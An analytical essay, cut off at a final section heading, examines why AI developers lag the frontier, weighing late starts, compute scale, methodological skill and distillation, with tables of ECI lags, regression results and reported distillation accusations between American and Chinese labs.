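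The lag grows only if the follower can't get the same benefit from equally good models. One possible reason is a lack of compute. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, so 1,000 such researchers would use about $600 million worth in a year of 250 working days. A follower without that much compute would speed up less. But a follower that buys access to a leader's model can use it for research before building an equally good one, which would shorten the lag. Leaders can limit this by keeping their best models internal, as Anthropic did with the three models that METR examined.

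AI-assisted research could widen the gap from now on, but it can hardly explain why followers were already months behind in 2023 and 2024. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July 2026, but thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

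### Moving at the same speed

The leaders and their followers have improved at similar speeds. The best Chinese model was 3.0 ECI points behind the frontier in January 2025 and 5.2 points behind in July 2026. The frontier gained about 21 points over those 18 months, or roughly 14 a year, so the best Chinese models gained about 19, or roughly 12.5 a year. Similarly, Epoch AI estimates that the average open-weight lag was 3.5 months for the period since 2023 and four months for early 2026.

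A head start would produce this pattern, but so would a constant ratio between the follower's compute and the leader's. If the follower always has a fifth of the leader's compute and both budgets grow steadily, the follower also reaches each level after a fairly constant delay.

The histories of single developers are more revealing, because a developer's start date never changes. If DeepSeek trailed because it lacked experience, its lag should have shrunk as it trained more models. The lag fell from 14 months in May 2024 to one month in January 2025, but rose to about eight months with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, so something other than lateness must have caused the increase.

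### Does the order of starting predict the lag?

In early 2026, an analyst converted each developer's ECI scores into months behind the frontier. The analyst drew a straight line through the scores of frontier models released since April 2024, which rises by about 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month. A developer's lag is the time since the line reached that developer's best score. A negative lag means the developer was ahead of the line.

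The table lists the developers in order of start date. For most, this is when they published their first large model, but for Alibaba and the French company Mistral, it is when they released the first model in their current line.

| Developer | Start | Shortest lag, in months | Longest lag, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2020 | −1.6 (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) |
| Google | May 2021 | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) |
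| Anthropic | December 2021 | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) |
| Meta | May 2022 | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) |
| Alibaba | April 2023 | 3.3 (July 2025) | 10.0 (April 2025) |
| Mistral | September 2023 | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (February 2026) |
| xAI | November 2023 | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) |
| DeepSeek | November 2023 | 1.8 (January 2025) | 11.9 (December 2024) |

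Google and Anthropic each have their shortest and longest lags in the same month, because each released a new model after a long gap. The longest lag therefore depends partly on how often a developer releases models.

Differences of two or three months in this table mean little. In the analyst's example, a score of 137.5 matches the frontier of February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130 in June 2024, would have been about two months ahead of that frontier line, but the table always puts Anthropic at least 1.2 months behind.

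Starting early may help. The three developers that started earliest also rank lowest on longest lag. A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, with 1 for complete agreement and 0 for none. The correlation is 0.66 between start date and longest lag, and 0.46 between start date and shortest lag. With only eight developers, either could be due to chance. Meta is the biggest exception, since it started before four of the others but has the longest lag. Without Meta, the correlation between start date and longest lag rises to 0.85.

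But the correlation depends entirely on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which also have some of the largest compute budgets. Among the other five developers, the later starters tended to have shorter lags. xAI and DeepSeek started last and came closest to the frontier. Meta, which started first, never came as close. Start date helps predict which companies are in the leading group, but not how far behind the others are.

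### Developers at the same age

Comparing developers at the same age avoids counting a late start against the newer ones. The next table shows how long each developer took to get from its first large model to its first model near the frontier. "Large" means using at least 50 billion parameters for each token, and "near the frontier" means no more than about a month behind at release. Each date is when the developer published, announced or released the model.

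| Developer | First large model | First model near the frontier | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3, May 2020 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 0 |
| Google | LaMDA, May 2021 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | 3.0 |
| Anthropic | 52-billion-parameter research model, December 2021 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 2.5 |
| Meta | OPT-175B, May 2022 | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 2.2 |
| Z.ai | GLM-130B, August 2022 | None by June 2026 | Over 3.8 |
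| Moonshot | Kimi Chat, October 2023 (size undisclosed) | None by July 2026 | Over 2.7 |
| xAI | Grok-1, November 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek LLM 67B, November 2023 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 1.2 |

Some entries are debatable. Epoch AI gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points against 128.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but Claude 3 Opus already led its competitors in Anthropic's own tests in March 2024. Grok 3 was at the frontier in xAI's own tests in February 2025, five months before Grok 4. Llama 3.1-405B qualifies because Epoch AI found that it matched the best closed model for a time, although it was five months behind by the trend line above. Kimi K3 would qualify on Artificial Analysis's index but not on the ECI.

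Even allowing for this, the developers that started later and did reach the frontier got there faster. That isn't good evidence that they were more capable, because Google and Anthropic had to work out a great deal that xAI and DeepSeek could read in published papers. The algorithmic progress that Mertens and colleagues measured had also cut the compute needed to reach a given score. Chips had improved too, and the Nvidia H100s in Colossus are about three times as fast as the A100s on which Meta trained OPT-175B. New companies can also hire people who have already trained large models elsewhere, so their staff can have more experience than the company's age suggests.

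The choice of companies adds to the effect, because the table omits startups that began in 2023 and gave up, so its late starters are mostly successful ones. The rising frontier biases the comparison in the opposite direction, since DeepSeek and xAI had to reach a much higher level in 2025 than Anthropic and Meta did in 2024.

The table still gives a rough limit on how long a late start holds a developer back. DeepSeek took 14 months to get from its first large model to the edge of the frontier, and xAI took 20. None of the later entrants did it in under a year, so a late start does seem to cause an initial delay. But the delay needn't last much longer than that, and by December 2026 every developer in the table had at least three years of experience with large models. Moonshot, xAI and DeepSeek published their first large models within two months of one another, so their start dates can't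 explain why xAI and DeepSeek had come within about a month of the frontier by July 2025 while Moonshot was still four months behind a year later.

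## The case that smaller scale causes the lag

Two developers that start in the same month can have very different amounts of compute, and according to the scale explanation, this alone is enough to put one behind the other. Few people in the field doubt that more compute makes better models. It is harder to determine how much of the difference between actual developers comes from compute.

### A regression on 809 models

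Mertens and colleagues made the most direct attempt to answer it. Their 809 models came out between October 2022 and March 2025, and their measure of capability is the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in academic subjects. They fitted this equation:

log-odds of the score = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + ε

The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so a score of 80% means odds of 4. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are easier to relate to compute than scores are because they have no upper limit, while scores stop at 100%. The researchers also corrected the scores for lucky guesses.

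C is training compute, and β is the gain in log-odds from a tenfold increase in compute. All models released in the same window of nine to twelve months share a period term. All models from the same company have the same developer term. Ten major developers each have their own term, and the rest have shared terms. ε is the remainder, which is specific to each model.

Dividing any of these other terms by β converts it to an equivalent increase in compute, in powers of ten. For example, models from the last period score 0.692 higher in log-odds than models from the first, after allowing for compute and developer. Since β is 0.789, that difference is equivalent to using 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5, times the compute.

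| Part of the equation | What it captures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Scale | Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds |
| Period | Methods that spread through the whole field | 7.5 times the compute between the first and last periods |
| Developer | Lasting differences between companies | Up to 61 times the compute |
| Remainder | Differences between one company's models | 41 times the compute between the 90th and 10th percentiles |

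Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and differences between individual models account for 47%. Many of the models are modified versions of the same base model, so some of that 47% probably reflects how well people adapted them.

The 61-fold difference is weaker evidence than it looks that skill matters more than scale, because it compares Nvidia with a group of small developers and comes partly from how the researchers count compute. Nvidia made its Minitron models by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. Microsoft, whose estimate is almost as high, trained its small Phi models largely on text written by larger models. The totals exclude the compute used for the larger models.

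The estimates for the leading companies are too imprecise to be of much use. OpenAI appears to be about ten times as efficient as the small developers, but the 95% interval runs from 0.2 to more than 500 times.

### What ten times the compute does to a score

Adding 0.789 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^0.789, or 2.2. A developer that scores 50% has odds of 1. With ten times the compute, its odds would be 2.2, which is a score of 2.2/3.2, or 69%.

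The effect seems weaker for large models. In an analysis of only the larger half of the major developers' models, 61 in all, the coefficient fell to 0.467. The table shows what both figures imply.

| Score before | Score with ten times the compute, all models | Score with ten times the compute, large models |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 29% |
| 50% | 69% | 61% |
| 80% | 90% | 86% |

The lower coefficient is more relevant to the lag, because the leaders and their closest followers all train large models. A developer with a tenth of the compute still loses a substantial number of points, but fewer than one would expect from the headline result.

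### How much of the frontier's progress comes from compute

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. This is a share of the top model's whole score, and it depends on the starting point chosen for compute. The change between two models is easier to interpret. Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, scored 30.2%, and GPT-4.5, the best of the last, scored 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. The researchers calculate that greater compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3, while GPT-4.5's unusually low compute efficiency subtracted 1.3.

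The 2.9 depends on a guess about GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI hasn't published. The researchers used an estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP from LifeArchitect.AI, a website that collects such figures. That estimate is almost certainly too high. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, about the size of xAI's Colossus in 2024, would have needed roughly three years to do that much work at 40% of its maximum speed, and about four months to do a tenth of it.

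The next table recalculates the contribution of compute with a lower figure for GPT-4.5, with the large-model coefficient, and with both.

| Assumptions | Contribution of compute, out of 2.5 |
|---|---|
| As published | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the estimated compute | 2.1 |
| Large-model coefficient | 1.7 |
| Both changes | 1.3 |

Compute still accounts for about half of the improvement under the least favourable assumptions, but 80–90% is too confident.

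The researchers repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect.AI estimates and again found that compute mattered most. However, their compute figure for the top model in that version, DeepSeek-V3, is too high. It is 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches a calculation that uses all 671 billion of the model's parameters instead of the 37 billion active on each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the correct figure is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, only four times as much as for Llama 2 70B. At 0.789 per tenfold increase in compute, this difference explains about a quarter of DeepSeek-V3's improvement over Llama 2. Better methods, better data or greater skill must explain the rest.

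This doesn't refute the scale explanation of the lag, which is about differences between developers at one time. DeepSeek-V3 came out two months before GPT-4.5 and scored 73.2%, which is 0.7 lower in log-odds than GPT-4.5's score. If GPT-4.5 used 4 × 10^26 FLOP, it used about 120 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, which predicts a difference of 1.0 with the large-model coefficient and 1.6 with the general one. DeepSeek's shortage of compute was more than enough to explain why it trailed, and it made up part of the shortage through greater efficiency. One pair of models can't settle whether scale causes the lag, particularly when one of them was unusually inefficient.

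### Why the study doesn't test lateness

None of these estimates compares the effect of compute with the effect of a late start. The period terms capture the calendar date, which is the same for old and new companies. The developer terms absorb start dates together with every other lasting difference between companies. If late starters used their compute less well, their developer terms would be lower, but nobody could tell from the regression that lateness was the reason.

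The developer terms show no sign of such a penalty, though they may be weak evidence. 01.AI, a Chinese startup founded in 2023, gets about 23 times as much from its compute as the small developers do, compared with six times for Google and five for Meta. xAI, which also started in 2023, comes out slightly ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the uncertainty is far larger than the differences between the three.

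A proper test would add a term for experience:

γ × log₁₀(1 + E)

E would be the number of large models a developer had trained before the current one. If experience helps at a given level of compute, γ should be positive. If γ were 0.79, the same as β, a developer that had already trained nine large models would get as much from its compute as a beginner would from ten times that amount. If γ were close to zero, late starters would trail only because they had less compute or for reasons unrelated to experience.

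Counting training runs works better than counting years because the number of completed runs rises at a different pace for each developer. A developer's age is today's date minus its start date, and the equation already has terms that account for both, so age adds no new information.

The analysis would also need figures for R&D compute, since companies with more experience usually run more experiments. It should include developers that gave up as well as survivors. Most developers don't publish the number of large runs they have completed, let alone the compute they spend on experiments, so outsiders can't run this test yet.

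### Another test might give compute less credit

Many MMLU-Pro questions require factual knowledge, and larger models learn more facts. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems. Compute still accounted for most of the performance at the frontier (73–75%). Shared progress was equivalent to using 11 times the compute, compared with 7.5 times on MMLU-Pro, and the spread within companies was 186-fold, compared with 41-fold.

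The contrast between knowledge and mathematics is sharper in a larger collection of models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from about 7,000 model versions to estimate the best score that developers could realistically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted a curve to the models of one period, then checked whether models from the next period stayed below it. The curve hardly changed between periods on MMLU-Pro and three other tests, but newer models kept scoring above it on mathematics.

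They also estimated that, over the years they studied, the best realistic score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Better training therefore improved small models much more in mathematics than on a broad test of knowledge. MMLU-Pro is close to the most favourable test for the scale explanation.

The study's data stop in March 2025, before most developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale, and Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1. When those models were included, frontier progress depended less on compute, although compute remained the largest factor. Reinforcement learning also needs a great deal of compute, so a developer short of chips would still be at a disadvantage when using it. But pretraining compute alone now predicts less well how good a model will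 be.

### A good model can trail because it is small

A developer with excellent methods may still trail because its model has too few parameters. The clearest evidence concerns factual knowledge. A model can work out the answer to an algebra problem, but it can't deduce the year a little-known museum opened, so it has to store that fact in its parameters or look it up.

For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions of this kind, from well-known facts to very obscure ones, and tested models of known size on them. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, models with ten times as many parameters answered about 15 percentage points more of the questions correctly. At a fixed size, scores rose by only 0.13 points per month of release date, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Over a similar period, models of a fixed size gained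 about two points a month on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test that depends more on reasoning.

For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge better than the number active on each token. Chinese developers tend to build models with few active parameters and many inactive ones, which saves compute during training and still gives the models plenty of capacity to store facts.

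Li also used the test to estimate the size of closed models. Several appear larger than the largest open-weight model in the sample, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. However, each estimate could be about three times too high or too low, and a model that often declines to answer looks smaller than it is. Knowledge is also only part of capability, and a model with a search engine can look up many of the facts it doesn't know.

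### The chips limit how large a model can be

Even a developer that has the compute to train a very large model may not be able to run it for customers at a reasonable price. A running model needs all its parameters in the fast memory attached to the chips, along with a record of each conversation in progress. Chips in the same server or rack exchange data much faster than chips in separate ones, so a model is cheapest to run when everything fits inside a single group of closely connected chips.

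A standard server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of this memory. If half of it holds the conversations and each parameter takes one byte, the server has room for a model of 320 billion parameters. Nvidia's newer GB200 rack connects 72 chips and has about 14,000 gigabytes, enough for 7 trillion parameters on the same assumptions. Storing each parameter in half a byte doubles both limits.

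The same hardware also affects training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces enormous amounts of text while attempting practice tasks. If the model is spread over many servers and runs slowly, the developer completes fewer rounds of training in the same time. A company could know how to build a frontier model and still choose a smaller one because of the chips it has.

How far this explains the actual ranking of developers is conjecture. In one version, Google and Anthropic could offer larger models in 2025 because they had access to Google's and Amazon's chips, which come in larger connected groups, while OpenAI had to keep its main model small until it had enough of Nvidia's new racks. The memory figures are public, but the companies don't publish the sizes of these models, and existing estimates come from prices, speeds and guesswork. Some observers similarly defend Meta's early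 Muse models by assuming they are small.

Hardware limits make large models slower and more expensive, but they don't make it impossible to run large models or to compete with smaller ones. DeepSeek ran DeepSeek-V3 on units of 320 chips spread over 40 servers, so a model doesn't have to fit into one group of chips. If OpenAI did have smaller models than Google in late 2025, that didn't stop GPT-5.2 Pro from overtaking Gemini 3 Pro on the ECI, although GPT-5.2 Pro also uses extra compute on each answer.

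The handicap is likely to last longest in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026 because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. This memory holds a model's parameters, so the shortage limits both how many chips Chinese developers can buy and how large a model they can run cheaply on them. Even so, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only about five ECI points behind the frontier in July 2026.

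### Some better methods help large developers more

Better methods should help followers by reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. But if a method saves more compute in large training runs than in small ones, leaders gain more from it.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence of this when they tried to account for an earlier estimate by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others that language models had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern model to measure each one's effect. Together, the changes they tested gave less than a tenfold gain at that size. Adding other people's estimates for methods they hadn't tested still left the total below 100-fold.

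They then compared LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The best language models before 2017 were LSTMs, which process text one token after another. Modern models are transformers, which can process many tokens in parallel during training. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly poor level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The researchers extended this trend to the larger training runs of 2023 and estimated that transformers had a 352-fold advantage.

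Gundlach and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind in how developers divide their compute. Until 2022, many followed advice to spend most of any increase on a larger model. Later research showed that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model. The efficiency lost to the earlier mistake increases with scale, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain from correcting it at 3.7-fold by 2023.

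Together with the other improvements, this gives a total gain of 3,360 times for a typical large run in 2023, but only about 20 times for a very small run of 10^16 FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the larger gain, measured in logarithms.

These numbers are rough. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, and extending the trend that far magnifies small errors. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an earlier total of 6,930, about twice the current one.

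There is also evidence that small models have improved faster than this suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, by a factor of 700. But it notes that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute.

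The scale effect has a more important limit as an explanation of today's lag. Every serious developer already uses transformers and knows how to balance model size against training text, so lacking either can't be why DeepSeek is behind OpenAI. The scale effect would widen the current gap only if the gains from newer methods also grow with scale, and the analysis by Gundlach and colleagues ends in 2023.

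The 809-model study offers a weak test of this. If recent methods had helped large models more, the benefit of extra compute should have grown over time. When Mertens and colleagues allowed this benefit, β, to change, it rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the increase was well within the margin of error. Shared progress also appeared to help larger models more. It was worth about a 50-fold increase in compute for the larger half of the major developers' models and less than a twofold increase for the smaller half, though the margins of error were very wide. Zhang and colleagues found that among newly tested models, the best mathematics scores rose mainly for those with the most compute.

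If the pattern holds, a follower can't rely on published methods to close the gap, because the leaders can use the same methods with more compute and may gain more from them. Epoch AI also argues that greater efficiency is unlikely to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

By contrast, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a working paper by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, predicts that extra compute will matter less and less, and that even the companies that expand fastest will eventually gain little over those with modest budgets (described in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2026). All three worked on the study of LSTMs and transformers, and Thompson is also an author of the 809-model study.

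The two positions can be reconciled because the same gap in compute produces a smaller gap in scores as both developers approach 100% on a test. In the 809-model regression, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute always trails by 0.79 in log-odds. This means the follower scores 31% when the leader scores 50%, and 98% when the leader scores 99%. At that point the follower has caught up for anyone who needs only the skills in that test, but the old gap would reappear on a harder one.

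## The case that copying and skill matter more than either

DeepSeek was a young company with far fewer chips than OpenAI, yet it released R1 only months after o1. Neither a late start nor scarce compute would lead us to expect so short a gap. A third view is that followers can make up for both disadvantages by getting more out of the compute they have. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined three ways a follower with about a tenth of the leaders' compute could do this: inventing better methods, rebuilding the leaders' methods, or distilling the leaders' models.

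A follower can get ahead only through invention, and a better method narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. For example, if a leader has ten times a follower's compute and a new method halves the compute both need, the leader still has a tenfold advantage.

### Inventing better methods

A company short of compute has a reason to look for savings. DeepSeek developed a way to compress the record of each conversation that a running model keeps in memory, and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute and compares several attempts at the same task. Followers can also take risks more easily, because an idea that fails in a small training run wastes much less money than one that fails in a run many times larger. Leaders may therefore prefer methods they already trust.

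Moonshot says Kimi K3 is an example. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs the company's business with corporate customers, credited the model's performance to original changes in its architecture. The company says these changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, released a year earlier. That is good progress, but not clearly faster than the rest of the field's. Mertens and colleagues measured a 7.5-fold gain across the whole field between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly threefold a year. Moonshot's figure covers only architecture, so its total gain may be larger.

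Leaders have the advantage in testing ideas because some methods work in small models but fail in large ones, and the only sure test is a large experiment. Google and OpenAI, both with plenty of compute, developed modern transformer language models, the scaling laws that relate compute to performance, and reasoning models. Epoch AI concedes that these inventions may not have required much compute, but still thinks leaders are more likely than followers to invent faster. Followers also tend to publish their findings, which leaders can then use.

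### People, data and judgement

Better researchers could give a follower an edge that compute figures don't measure, but the leaders can pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Some researchers who train abroad return home, including Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin. He studied at Tsinghua University under Tang Jie, who later founded Z.ai, and then took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in the United States. Antena 3's *Ce este „Kimi K3”, noul model chinez de inteligență artificială* reports that he turned down a job with a senior Apple executive and started his company in China. Careers like his spread skills between countries and between rival companies. But researchers also move to the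 leading developers, especially from universities with little compute.

Good data can matter as much as good people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was smaller than Anthropic's Opus, yet for a time it was the company's best model. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert attributes much of this to high-quality training data that Anthropic produced with versions of Opus. Some followers also have data that the leaders lack. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* mentions ByteDance's video and the usage data from Xiaomi's devices, an advantage that independent startups such as Moonshot don't have.

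Judgement and organisation are the hardest parts of skill to measure. A developer has to decide which experiments to run, which results to trust and when to commit its chips to a final run, while its hardware, data and software are changing. Plenty of compute doesn't guarantee good decisions. Epoch AI suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 performed poorly for the compute they used. The developer effects in the 809-model study can't isolate skill either.

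Skill probably explains why some followers do better than others with similar resources. It is a weaker explanation of why followers as a group stay so close to the frontier, because nothing suggests they are more skilled than the companies that spend twice as much.

### Rebuilding the leaders' methods

Copying a method takes fewer resources than discovering it, because the copier doesn't have to repeat the failed attempts. Ideas spread through papers, gossip and job changes, and sometimes a developer only needs to know that something is possible. Once one company has shown that an approach works, others can concentrate on it instead of spreading their effort across alternatives.

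Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, won a scientific competition in late 2020. Outsiders then knew only the outline of its design, but within about seven months a small academic team had built a similar program called RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold used perhaps half as much training compute and scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

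Several companies likewise released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of its speculative figure for o1. It has also heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the basic method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

That last story, if true, shows why copying favours followers less than it first seems. Leaders also copy, and they can apply a copied method with more chips. They can also learn much more easily from an open-weight model with a detailed technical report than followers can from a closed model.

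Economists have tried to measure how much companies gain from one another's research. Epoch AI cites one estimate that a company's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology spend 10% more on R&D. Market value is a poor proxy for a model's capability, but an effect of that size gives little reason to think that borrowed ideas can replace nine tenths of a compute budget.

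### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation lets a follower copy a model's abilities without knowing how the leader produced them. In the strict sense, a student model learns the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* distinguishes this from the everyday sense, which is training on a stronger model's outputs. Rivals of a closed model can only use the everyday kind, because they don't have access to the full probabilities.

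Written answers are still very useful. A student that learns by trial and error may need many attempts to solve a hard problem even once, and the only feedback it then gets is that the answer was right. A worked solution from the teacher gives it thousands of tokens of reasoning to imitate.

DeepSeek tested this by training several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The table compares the resulting models with R1 on AIME (a hard mathematics competition), MATH (generally easier competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

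| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within ten points of R1 on all three tests, although R1 has about 20 times as many parameters in total. The smallest still did well on MATH but scored only a little over a third as high as R1 on AIME. It scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

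Epoch AI compared the distilled students with ordinary models that reach the same scores. The ordinary models needed several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond and multiple orders of magnitude more on MATH. The two results differ too much for either to represent capability in general.

There is less evidence on broad ability. Olmo 3, an open model from the American research institute Ai2, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other techniques, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people who compared the two models' answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

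One of these comparisons counts tokens and the other counts parameters, and neither count converts neatly into compute. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could reduce the compute needed for broad capability several-fold. If it cut the requirement to a third, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would still need a little over three times what it has to match the leader.

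Distillation favours followers more than invention or replication does, because a leader has no stronger outside model to learn from. But leaders also distil their own models, including unreleased ones that rivals cannot use.

### Anthropic's accusations and the replies

Developers say little about how much they distil their rivals' models, so most of the evidence comes from companies that object to the practice. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said all three sought reasoning or agent skills, and that MiniMax and Moonshot also targeted coding. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign,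 MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much larger numbers. The daily averages below assume that "May to July" means the full three months.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
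| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Some exchanges were for purposes other than training data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that Z.ai used Claude to grade and clean data.

Even so, the quantities are large for post-training. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which puts the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns in the February account at 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's equivalent dataset had about 20 billion. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

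The accused companies have either denied distillation or said nothing. In February, DeepSeek had not publicly answered a similar accusation from OpenAI (Liu, 2026, *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*). Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when Anthropic's claims were covered in June (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The same article quotes a Chinese expert, formerly of the AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress. China's commerce ministry later called American claims groundless and said companies everywhere, including in the United States, use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

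In July, a White House adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Moonshot employee Randy Xian's sarcastic reply that the company must then have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Xian was counting from 1 July, but even the five weeks since Fable 5 first came out would have left little time to use it as a main teacher. The timing doesn't rule out distillation from older Claude models. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers.

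A model can pick up that habit from AI-written text on the web, so it isn't proof of deliberate copying. Dean Ball, who leads work on "strategic futures" at OpenAI, acknowledged in July that distillation could not account for K3's performance. But by the end of September, the company was accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

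American developers also copy from Chinese ones. The startup Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin post-training its Inkling model, according to Sequoia's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reports that Beijing has accused American firms of training on Chinese models.

### How much the followers gain from it

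The accusations make it likely that some developers distil on a large scale, but they don't show how much this improves their models. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and agent tasks from distilling fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It hasn't published those experiments, and it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

Lambert is more sceptical. Outputs from a good teacher model sometimes make a student worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand, and a follower has to work out which data to use and how to combine it with its own. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The teams behind the leading fully open reasoning datasets have struggled to switch to stronger models, and have often got better results from a smaller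 one. In his view, distillation helps most when a developer enters a field where it has little data, such as advanced physics. The developer starts with the copied answers, then does a great deal of reinforcement learning.

In that second stage, reinforcement learning, a developer can't substitute a rival's answers for its own model's attempts at each task, because training corrects the mistakes the model itself makes. Generating those attempts accounts for most of the compute. As developers have expanded reinforcement learning, the share of a model's final performance that comes from imitation has fallen.

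*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a June 2026 essay, similarly argues that frontier outputs are an efficient way to get a model started on reasoning but not the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnected expects that losing access to them would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent startups most. Anthropic tightened its defences in autumn 2026, so future models may test this prediction.

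### Why distilled models can look better on benchmarks than in use

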